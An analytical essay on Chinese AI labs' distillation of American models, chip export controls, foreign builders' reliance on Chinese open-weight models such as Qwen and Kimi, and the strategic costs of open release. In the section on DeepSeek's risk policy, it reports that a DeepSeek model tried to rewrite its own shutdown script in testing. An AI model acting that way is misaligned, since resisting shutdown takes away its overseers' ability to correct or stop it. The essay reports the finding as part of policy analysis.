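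The White House joined in a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology. Officials said that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI specialists called the accusation political, said officials had shown no evidence for it, and noted that a model's output isn't under copyright.

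Xian's dates make Moonshot's case look slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Five weeks is still very little time to collect data and train on it, and Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no influence on K3. But the reply doesn't address older Claude models, which were the subject of Anthropic's February figures for Moonshot.

On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July, a week or two before K3 came out, so the campaign can hardly have shaped that model, though it could have helped a later one.

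All these counts come from the American companies' own records, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the labs they accuse. More importantly, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab gained. If each exchange ran to 10,000–25,000 tokens, as Interconnects assumes, Anthropic's February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax come to 150–400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3.

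DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have mattered, though Interconnects dismisses them as too few. On the same assumption, they come to 1.5–3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's own R1 into another model. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and used some of the exchanges for other purposes, such as grading answers, so it probably gained much less than a beginner would have.

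### What a lab with a tenth of the compute can do

Distillation, or training on the outputs of another lab's models, appeals most to labs that are short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's April analysis considers whether a lab with far less compute can keep up by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models. For each approach, it examines whether the smaller lab gains more than the larger one, because a method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

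Poorer labs don't seem to have an advantage in inventing new methods. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning models. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards risky designs that save compute, like DeepSeek's, while a leader risking an enormous training run may prefer methods it knows. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay more for talent. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

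Followers can replicate new methods, but it takes time. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the follower, especially if it publishes its methods and weights.

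Training on outputs is the most promising of the three. Epoch compares R1's scores with those of the smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs:

| Model | Weights used per token (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
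| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult American school mathematics contest, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The student with 14 billion weights came within about ten points of its teacher on AIME while using less than half as many weights per token. The smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability on AIME and GPQA but kept much of it on MATH, the easiest of the three tests. A government that tested its distilled model only on MATH would therefore overestimate how close it was to catching up.

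The amount of pretraining compute that distillation saved also varied by task. Epoch estimates that the reduction was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but less than tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform like one with 40% of it.

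Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than in ordinary use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning. The leading labs can keep their strongest models to themselves.

### Is distillation central or marginal?

Anthropic thinks that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs have talented people but not enough compute. It says that they stay close through distillation and through American chips, which they use in breach of export controls or in foreign data centres that the controls didn't reach. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they dealt with both. SCSP also treats distillation as a major route by which American capabilities reach Chinese firms.

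Lambert agrees that distillation helps but thinks it matters less every year. A model's final ability used to depend heavily on the examples it started with, but labs now do far more reinforcement learning, so those examples account for less of the result. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that smaller models have surprised researchers by working better. He thinks distillation is most useful when a lab moves into an area where the leaders are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems.

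A researcher at the AI company Zyphra who writes as Beren goes further and doubts that a cut-off would slow Chinese labs much. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any starting examples, using only reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. This was less efficient and the result was a bit odd, but it worked. Chinese labs could also get starting examples from human experts, as Western labs do by paying companies such as Scale and Surge, and China has plenty of experts who could write them. Beren thinks that Chinese labs prefer to learn from models because it is much cheaper and easier.

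But outputs can also help with reinforcement learning more than this argument implies. Beren says the real difficulty is building enough varied problems with reliable ways to check the answers. Anthropic reports that some of the labs used Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on these tasks still learns from its own answers, as it must, because only the questions come from Claude.

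Anthropic's case is weakest on cause and effect. Chinese models could have improved through distillation, better engineering or both, and test scores can't separate the two. SCSP acknowledges this and says Chinese labs have made real engineering gains. Its chart shows Chinese models closest to American ones in January 2025 and further behind that November. If large-scale distillation were the main thing closing the gap, one might have expected the gap to keep narrowing, though American labs were also spending much more on compute by then.

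Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation lets Chinese labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines, the people and software that produce and check training examples. Spying seems to have reduced East Germany's own research in a similar way. Without its supplier, such a lab would lose the outputs and also have to build the pipeline it had skipped. This gap is harder to measure than the number of exchanges, but DeepSeek's experiment suggests that at least one lab could manage.

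### The delays of November 2026

By the autumn, American companies had made distillation noticeably harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, describes the effects on two labs. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not yet done so. One person familiar with the work said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

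Moonshot also slowed down. It responded by starting to distil models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes, a person familiar with the company told Reuters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other Chinese developers are now turning to Gemini, citing people with direct knowledge. If Google tightens its safeguards as well, the labs will have fewer models to distil.

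The chip rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the older export controls didn't cover because the chips never went to China. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese firms with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI site.

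DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about five months to train in full on 750 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A lab that stayed under the threshold at one data centre could therefore train a model that was good by late-2024 standards, but slowly and with no chips left over for experiments. GLM-5.5 has more than four times as many weights as V3.

One of Reuters' sources thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has more to lose because it rents its training compute abroad. Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial for Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost all foreign compute, it would expect its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of every six months, and Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027.

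As a rough calculation, suppose each major Moonshot release is three months behind the frontier when it appears, as Kimi K3 roughly was. With a release every six months, the company's best model would go from three months behind to nine before its successor arrived, for an average of six. With a release every twelve months, the average would be nine. This assumes Moonshot gets just as close each time, which is optimistic for a lab with less compute. Smaller upgrades between major releases, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would make up some of the difference.

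All the reports rest on unnamed sources, and most of the figures are forecasts. AI labs often miss launch dates for ordinary reasons, and a late company might prefer to blame Washington. Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If that is true, the pressure on Z.ai produced a useful invention, as some economists would expect, but the claim needs independent testing.

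### Which dependence limits the labs?

Chinese labs could lose access to American model weights, model outputs or chips. These losses would differ greatly in size and in how long it would take to find replacements.

Losing access to American open-weight models would hurt Chinese labs least, since the best open models now come from other Chinese labs. Labs can also distil from those models, and Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to distil from than closed ones because researchers can modify them.

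Losing the outputs of American models does more harm. It seems to have delayed GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot, and it is the only one of the three losses that sources blame for a delay that has already happened. But the labs can switch to another American company's model, as Moonshot did within months, use open models, pay human experts, or begin reinforcement learning with fewer examples. If all the companies with closed models cut them off at once, the remaining substitutes would be slower and more expensive, and the leading labs' newest abilities would take longer to reach China, though a delay of months seems more likely than a halt.

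Chips are much harder to replace. Anthropic cites an estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for export controls, so it has reason to choose low figures, but others also see China falling behind. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "large and growing deficit in computing power". Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. According to Constantin, Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Neither would be likely to replace what it rents now within a few months.

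The dependence on outputs is partly a dependence on chips. A lab that buys answers from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's computers to produce its training data, and Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone who can't get enough hardware. Without the answers, the lab has to generate more data on its own machines. Some of the delay that Reuters' source attributed to safeguards may therefore be due to a shortage of chips, which mattered less while labs could buy answers cheaply.

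The evidence suggests, though not as strongly as one would like, that chips are the tightest limit. Earlier controls didn't stop Chinese labs from staying within months of the frontier, partly because they could rent chips abroad, and the rule restricting such rentals was only a week old when Reuters reported. The Soviet Ryad programme faced a comparable shortage of integrated circuits. Chinese labs are better placed than Ryad's factories were because the labs' engineers understand the technology and can improve it. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, so it may be the first of these labs to show how far engineering skill can make up for weaker hardware.

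## What happens to those who build on Chinese open models?

In 2023 many Chinese developers started from Meta's Llama. By 2026 American companies and foreign governments were often starting from a Chinese model, usually one of Alibaba's Qwen family. Their experience provides new evidence of how building on another country's models affects those who do it, but it covers a short period, since most of them switched within the past two years.

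### How many builders use Chinese models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted the new derivatives that developers uploaded to Hugging Face each month. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of these derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese models together accounted for 70%. The European share, which had come almost entirely from the French company Mistral, fell from 58% to 4% over the same period. Qwen's February 2026 share may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but it had been 40% or more since May 2025.

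Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, but Hugging Face's August count, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, or 4.7 times as many as Llama had. Alibaba may be including models on other sites. Hugging Face also found that developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or about 40,000 in the first seven months of the year.

About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Automated software tests inflate the counts for the smallest models, while a company that downloads a large model once and runs it for a year may add only one download. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as the target for their size. Two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM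 4.7, fell short of their targets.

Scientists have moved towards Chinese models too, but much of the change happened inside China. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, used software to search 21 million articles for language models that researchers had actually used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used open-weight models, and 60.5% of those papers used Chinese ones. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, against 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used non-Chinese open models twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. OpenAI's GPT models were the most common choice overall.

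### American companies

Much of the public information about American companies that build on Chinese open models comes from the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November. The committee worked with the House Homeland Security Committee and examined three companies as illustrations, so the findings can't show how common the practice is.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food-delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so neither would appear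 in sales figures.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did much more work on its borrowed model. It built its flagship, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the public learned only after an outside developer recognised the base. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team compared possible base models on programming knowledge, tracking a program's state, predicting Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. The team then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text that was mostly code. This works like ordinary pretraining but starts from weights that already work.

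To test whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile, the team first tried it on a much smaller Qwen model. It pretrained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of compute, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning. A lab that pretrains from scratch relies on small experiments like this to plan its main training run.

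Cursor's team also changed DeepSeek's GRPO method, which scores each answer against its group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The team left out the division, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose four answers to a problem are all correct, but one leaves an untidy to-do list and scores 0.96 while the others score 1.00. The average is 0.99, so the untidy answer gets −0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.017, turns that into −1.73. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, the division would give the right answer +1.73, so training would discourage an untidy list as strongly as it encourages a solved problem.

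Composer 2's team tested it on two public benchmarks of software work. It scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which the team considered comparable to the best systems of March 2026.

Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model independently but started the next stage of training with examples written by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs, while Kimi's weights gave Thinking Machines a legal way to do it. American officials accuse Moonshot of having distilled American models, and if they are right, some American know-how is reaching American labs through a Chinese model.

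### Governments

Few governments have Cursor's engineers or budget. Consensus Drift notes that the index of state-backed AI covers 139 projects, 50 of them language models, in 56 jurisdictions. Singapore's state project SEA-LION, for example, is a family of models for South-East Asian languages built by adapting a foreign base model. It switched its base from Llama to Qwen, but the work was still adapting a foreign model.

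Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think most countries should aim to control where a model runs, what data it can access and who may use it. Smaller countries can realistically do this, but they can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge against sudden loss of access to closed models, like the one in June 2026, and add that these models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

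Other governments have asked for models of their own. South Korea, whose manufacturers once learned to design cars and chips from licensed foreign technology, set up a national contest for domestic models. In early 2026, a dispute arose over entrants' use of Chinese components. Any such contest has to decide which kinds of borrowing disqualify a model. A ban on all Chinese technology would disqualify teams that used somebody else's trained weights, but also teams that only copied a published design, which is a practice DeepSeek's engineers learned from.

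India has a similar argument over Sarvam, a lab backed to build a national model, which has been criticized for reselling DeepSeek. Sarvam replied that "we haven't changed our motto" (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Reselling needn't mean that Sarvam has given up on building its own model. Hyundai sold cars with licensed engines while a separate team worked on its own engine, but a lab that can earn money from DeepSeek will be tempted to move its engineers to whatever sells.

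### How builders left Llama

If builders became locked in to whatever open model they started with, most of them would still be using Llama. Lambert and Brand measured its use in two places, and Dunivin in a third:

| Where builders used Llama | Highest share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| New derivative models on Hugging Face | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Text that open models processed through OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) |
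| Scientific papers using one model family | 12.0% (2025) | 8.6% (first half of 2026) |

Customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, can switch models by changing a setting. Within a year they had almost completely stopped using Llama. Its recorded use fell to zero, but the true figure is probably slightly higher because the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Developers of derivative models took longer to switch because each derivative needs new training. Scientists switched most slowly, perhaps because they want results they can compare with earlier papers.

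Meta had meanwhile become a much less active supplier, releasing few open models in the year to spring 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Fortune reports that Meta had 227 million downloads and Google had 418 million in the 2026 figures Hugging Face published in August. But most builders weren't forced to leave Meta's models, and they seem to have left because better ones were available. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, seven months before Meta released Llama 4.

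The table overstates how many builders switched away from Llama. The number of derivatives was growing quickly, and a developer who started in 2026 and chose Qwen had never used Llama. Llama also kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite having so few new versions, so some people evidently stayed. Even so, Llama was the standard base for open development in the second half of 2024, and its position lasted about a year. Early popularity didn't lock builders in as it can in Brian Arthur's model, because they could choose again whenever a new AI model came out.

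This evidence is weaker on whether builders could leave Chinese models altogether. Builders who left Llama could switch to Qwen, but those leaving Qwen for DeepSeek or Kimi would still depend on Chinese labs. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees found the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo has since come out, but it also trails Moonshot's best model.

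### Is it another Huawei?

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republicans who chair the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen expect a similar outcome if Chinese models become established, with removal taking years and costing billions.

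The chairmen's own evidence suggests that Chinese models are easier to replace than Huawei equipment. They write in the foreword that replacing a model can take months. DoorDash told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost at once. DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence to Congress, so the real figure may be higher. It would have to be far higher to match Huawei, though, whose equipment has to be physically removed from cell towers.

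The chairmen have a better argument about finding the models. An engineer can see a Huawei antenna, but the buyer of a product may never know that its developer adapted and renamed a Chinese model to build it. Cursor's customers did not know that it had used Kimi until an outsider identified the model. The chairmen therefore want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product. The list would help a company judge its dependence on Chinese models, whether or not it then stopped using any of them.

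Companies that could switch in a week might also stay with Chinese models for years because the alternatives cost more to run. IANS reports that, in the chairmen's view, American developers don't yet offer the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. The companies' preference would be an ordinary commercial one, and it would disappear if a good, cheap American model came out. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" in the hope of making foreign users depend on Chinese technology. The binding would have to come from software, cloud services and trained staff, since the weights themselves bind hardly anyone.

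Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin reports that the company had set no timetable.

### If the releases stop

Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Sequoia, which cites the report, notes that Beijing had announced no final policy. China went further in October 2026 by proposing export restrictions, though DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered for open release.

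In August, Graham Webster warned against reading too much into Beijing's praise for open source (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Xi Jinping's July speech, which many people took as a promise to keep releasing weights, called for China to encourage open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. Beijing could stop the releases, so officials must have judged that models such as Kimi K3 didn't pose an unacceptable risk.

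Webster also explains why officials might want the releases to continue. Open models put Chinese technology into foreign companies, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services and challenge the high prices of American AI companies. They also help labs that are short of chips, because foreign users who download a model don't run it on the lab's hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the government already watches the internet closely. He thinks Beijing would more plausibly change its mind if a model helped attackers break into Chinese computer systems.

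Developers can also restrict releases themselves. The chairmen note that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 does for big hosting businesses. Users can keep a model they have already downloaded on the old terms, so the developer's bargaining power comes from the next version. A company like Airbnb therefore has a reason to keep its older model a bit longer, while a small company has little to worry about.

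Alibaba sells some closed models alongside its open ones. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists that model, released in February 2026, as closed-weight. The model scored 147 on Epoch's general index, while an open-weight Alibaba model dated three days earlier scored 148. Builders who used the open model were missing very little at that point. A closed flagship months ahead of Alibaba's best open model would be a much clearer warning to them.

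DeepSeek's new policy is the most detailed statement by a Chinese lab on when it would hold back weights. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks. It approves online service and open weights separately, so a model offered on DeepSeek's website may never be available for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The approvals are separate because downloaded weights don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. A week before the summary came out, the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek will therefore remove the filters when it tests any model it plans to release openly.

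The policy sorts models into three levels in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review"), explains the levels:

- L1 models are less capable in a risk area than the strongest open model available. DeepSeek can release their weights after ordinary safety tests.
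- L2 models match or beat the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. They need extra analysis, and a committee must approve any open release.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if tests show a comfortable margin of safety.

The levels depend on what other developers have published. A release that raises the open standard in a risk area can't be L1, so the committee will review the releases that foreign builders most want. This probably matters most for coding, because a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it. But the threshold rises whenever a competitor publishes something stronger, so a DeepSeek model that had needed the committee's approval could drop to L1 if Moonshot released a better model first. DeepSeek's caution would therefore slow foreign builders much more if other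 Chinese labs were cautious too.

The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it consults outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek polices itself, so it can relax its rules, and it says in the policy that it is still committed to open weights. So far the policy has changed the procedure but has not stopped any release that outsiders know of.

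### Why products would keep working but fall behind

If Chinese labs stopped releasing open models, no existing product would break, because downloaded weights keep working. Airbnb's model, for example, would summarise support calls next year as it does today.

Sequoia points out that builders use each new Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model as a stronger base for their products, a teacher for their own models and a source of artificial training data. A builder that lost access to new releases would lose all three, and would fall behind competitors that kept improving with better closed models. The size of the harm depends on the task. Summarising calls is a fairly fixed task, so a model that does it well enough now may do so for years. But Cursor's coding tool competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its customers would notice within months if its base model stopped improving.

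Builders that do more of their own training would fall behind more slowly. Cursor could use its coding tasks, tests and training software with another base model, and it could keep training Kimi K2.5 on newer code. Its team found that reinforcement learning improved both the model's average answer and the best of several attempts, so more training could probably still improve the model. A company that had only fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples could do much less.

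### Who is learning to make the next model?

Airbnb and DoorDash use and adapt models. They are probably right not to pretrain their own, since an American food-delivery company doesn't need to and could buy a model from several suppliers.

Thinking Machines can pretrain its own models, as it did with Inkling, so losing Kimi would leave it in a similar position to the Chinese labs that lost Claude.

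Of these cases, Cursor comes closest to a builder that started by adapting a model and went on to train one from scratch. Continued pretraining on a model with a trillion weights gave its engineers practice with large training runs, data selection and small-scale experiments. They didn't have to design the network, choose a mix of general text or keep a run stable from its first step, because Moonshot had already done so. In June 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced a general model with 1.5 trillion weights, trained from scratch with SpaceX on more than 100,000 chips, according to Zhidongxi's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). SpaceX had just agreed to buy the company. Grok 4.5, which is probably the same model, launched three weeks later, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

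Cursor went from adapting Kimi to helping to pretrain a model in about three months, but it did so with SpaceX's AI division, which had already made earlier versions of Grok and presumably supplied the chips and most of the pretraining experience. Cursor's engineers may have contributed mainly what they knew about code and reinforcement learning. Adapting Kimi made them useful partners for a lab that could already pretrain, but outsiders can't tell whether they could have done it alone.

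It also matters that this happened in the United States, where a company that outgrows its borrowed model can join a lab with 100,000 chips, hire people who have pretrained before or buy a closed model. A team in Singapore or India that became equally good at adapting models would find few such partners at home. American companies could rely on Chinese models for years and the country would still be able to make its own, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep training theirs. In a country with no such lab, the engineers who adapt models may make up most of the skilled AI workforce.

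Waiting is expensive for a country like that if it wants to reach the frontier. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a leading training run would cost between 8 and 43 times as much after three years. But most Qwen derivatives probably start from models small enough for a university to afford to imitate, judging by the download figures and the $5,000 attempt to match Qwen2-1.5B. A government that pays for some pretraining at that size, while its ministries use Qwen, would at least find out which of its engineers can pretrain a model.

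## What does open release cost the country that releases?

By 2026 Chinese models were running inside American booking services and South-East Asian state projects, and their users often paid China nothing. Some conclude that China is giving its technology away, and others that it is gaining influence while giving up little. Americans had much the same argument about Llama in 2023 and 2024.

The strategic cost of a release is the advantage a country gives up compared with what would have happened without it. Most people leave out this comparison. If a Chinese army laboratory adapts an American model, the cost to the United States depends on how much better that model is than whatever the laboratory would have used instead. The laboratory might otherwise have used a slightly worse Chinese model, in which case the cost is small, or it might have had no model at all.

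### What a country can lose and gain

Releasing a model can't be undone, and it can save rival labs time. It also gives rival armed forces and criminal hackers a model they can use immediately, and takes customers from companies that sell access to similar models.

Open release often takes sales from companies outside the releasing country. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use in July 2026. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. The companies losing these customers were mostly American, so their lost sales are a gain for China. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists the wish to undermine American labs' revenue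 as one of five reasons for China's releases. Chinese labs lose sales too, because any hosting company can download their models and compete with them.

An American release would mostly undercut other American companies. In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could afford to publish Llama because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. He also argued that secrecy wouldn't keep American models from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a portable drive. Closing the models, he wrote, would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

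Supporters of open weights accept that a release is permanent. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. A company that withholds a model can still publish it later, so uncertainty about what the model can do is a reason to wait a bit before releasing it.

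Open release may also give the releaser some hold over foreign users, because those who build on a model will want the next version. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies once supplied for telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it needed. But weights are much easier to replace than a telephone network, and most builders left Llama within about a year of its peak.

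Improvements can also flow back to the country that releases a model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to better versions, which attract more users. But developers publish most of their derivative models openly, so American labs can learn from them too. It is harder for rivals to share in the hosting customers, job applicants and investors that a release attracts. Webster notes that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how much a release can help them raise money and recruit talent.

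A popular model can also influence the tools and hardware that others build. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to design around. They also see China's support for open release as a response to its shortage of computing power. If that is right, China gains more from releasing than the United States would, because an American company with plenty of chips can serve foreign customers itself.

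Finally, an open release reduces demand for rival models. But Qwen replaced Llama mainly because it was better, so a steady supply of mediocre Llama models probably wouldn't have prevented that.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival lab trails the leader by seven months, the average Chinese lag in Epoch AI's estimate. If the leader publishes a model six months behind its own best, the rival saves at most about one month, because it would have matched that model a month later anyway. If the leader publishes its best model as soon as it is finished, the rival could save up to seven months.

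Each number is how far the follower's best alternative lags the frontier, minus how far the released model lags it. If the result is negative, the release saves the follower no time. The table also covers an army that trains no models itself and would otherwise use one twelve months behind the frontier.

| How far behind the released model is | Months saved by the rival lab | Same lab, if a model four months behind is already free | Months gained by the army | Same army, if a model four months behind is already free |
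|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 months | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Openly releasing a model gives a rival country no added capability if its labs can already download an equally good one. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.2's weights that June, Z.ai would have gained very little in overall capability, and other Chinese labs could already download GLM-5.2.

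An army gains more than an AI lab from a rival's open release because the army would otherwise have a worse model than the lab. It also benefits fully on the first day, since it only has to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it. If an army can use its own country's best models, its gain is closer to the lab's. Armies may also distrust a rival's weights, which could contain hidden back doors.

The benefit to the lab is harder to value because it depends on what its engineers can learn. If a lab seven months behind receives the leader's best model and learns nothing from it, it has a better model than it could have made, but within seven months it would have made one as good itself, and the gap is back to seven months. If its engineers have the chips and skill to use the model as a teacher, generate training data with it and study how it behaves, they might turn half the time saved into progress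 of their own. The lab's lag would then fall to three and a half months and stay there after the released model is out of date. The half is invented, because nobody has a good estimate of the true share. Chinese labs could certainly use the weights in these ways, though a shortage of chips would limit how fast they could do it.

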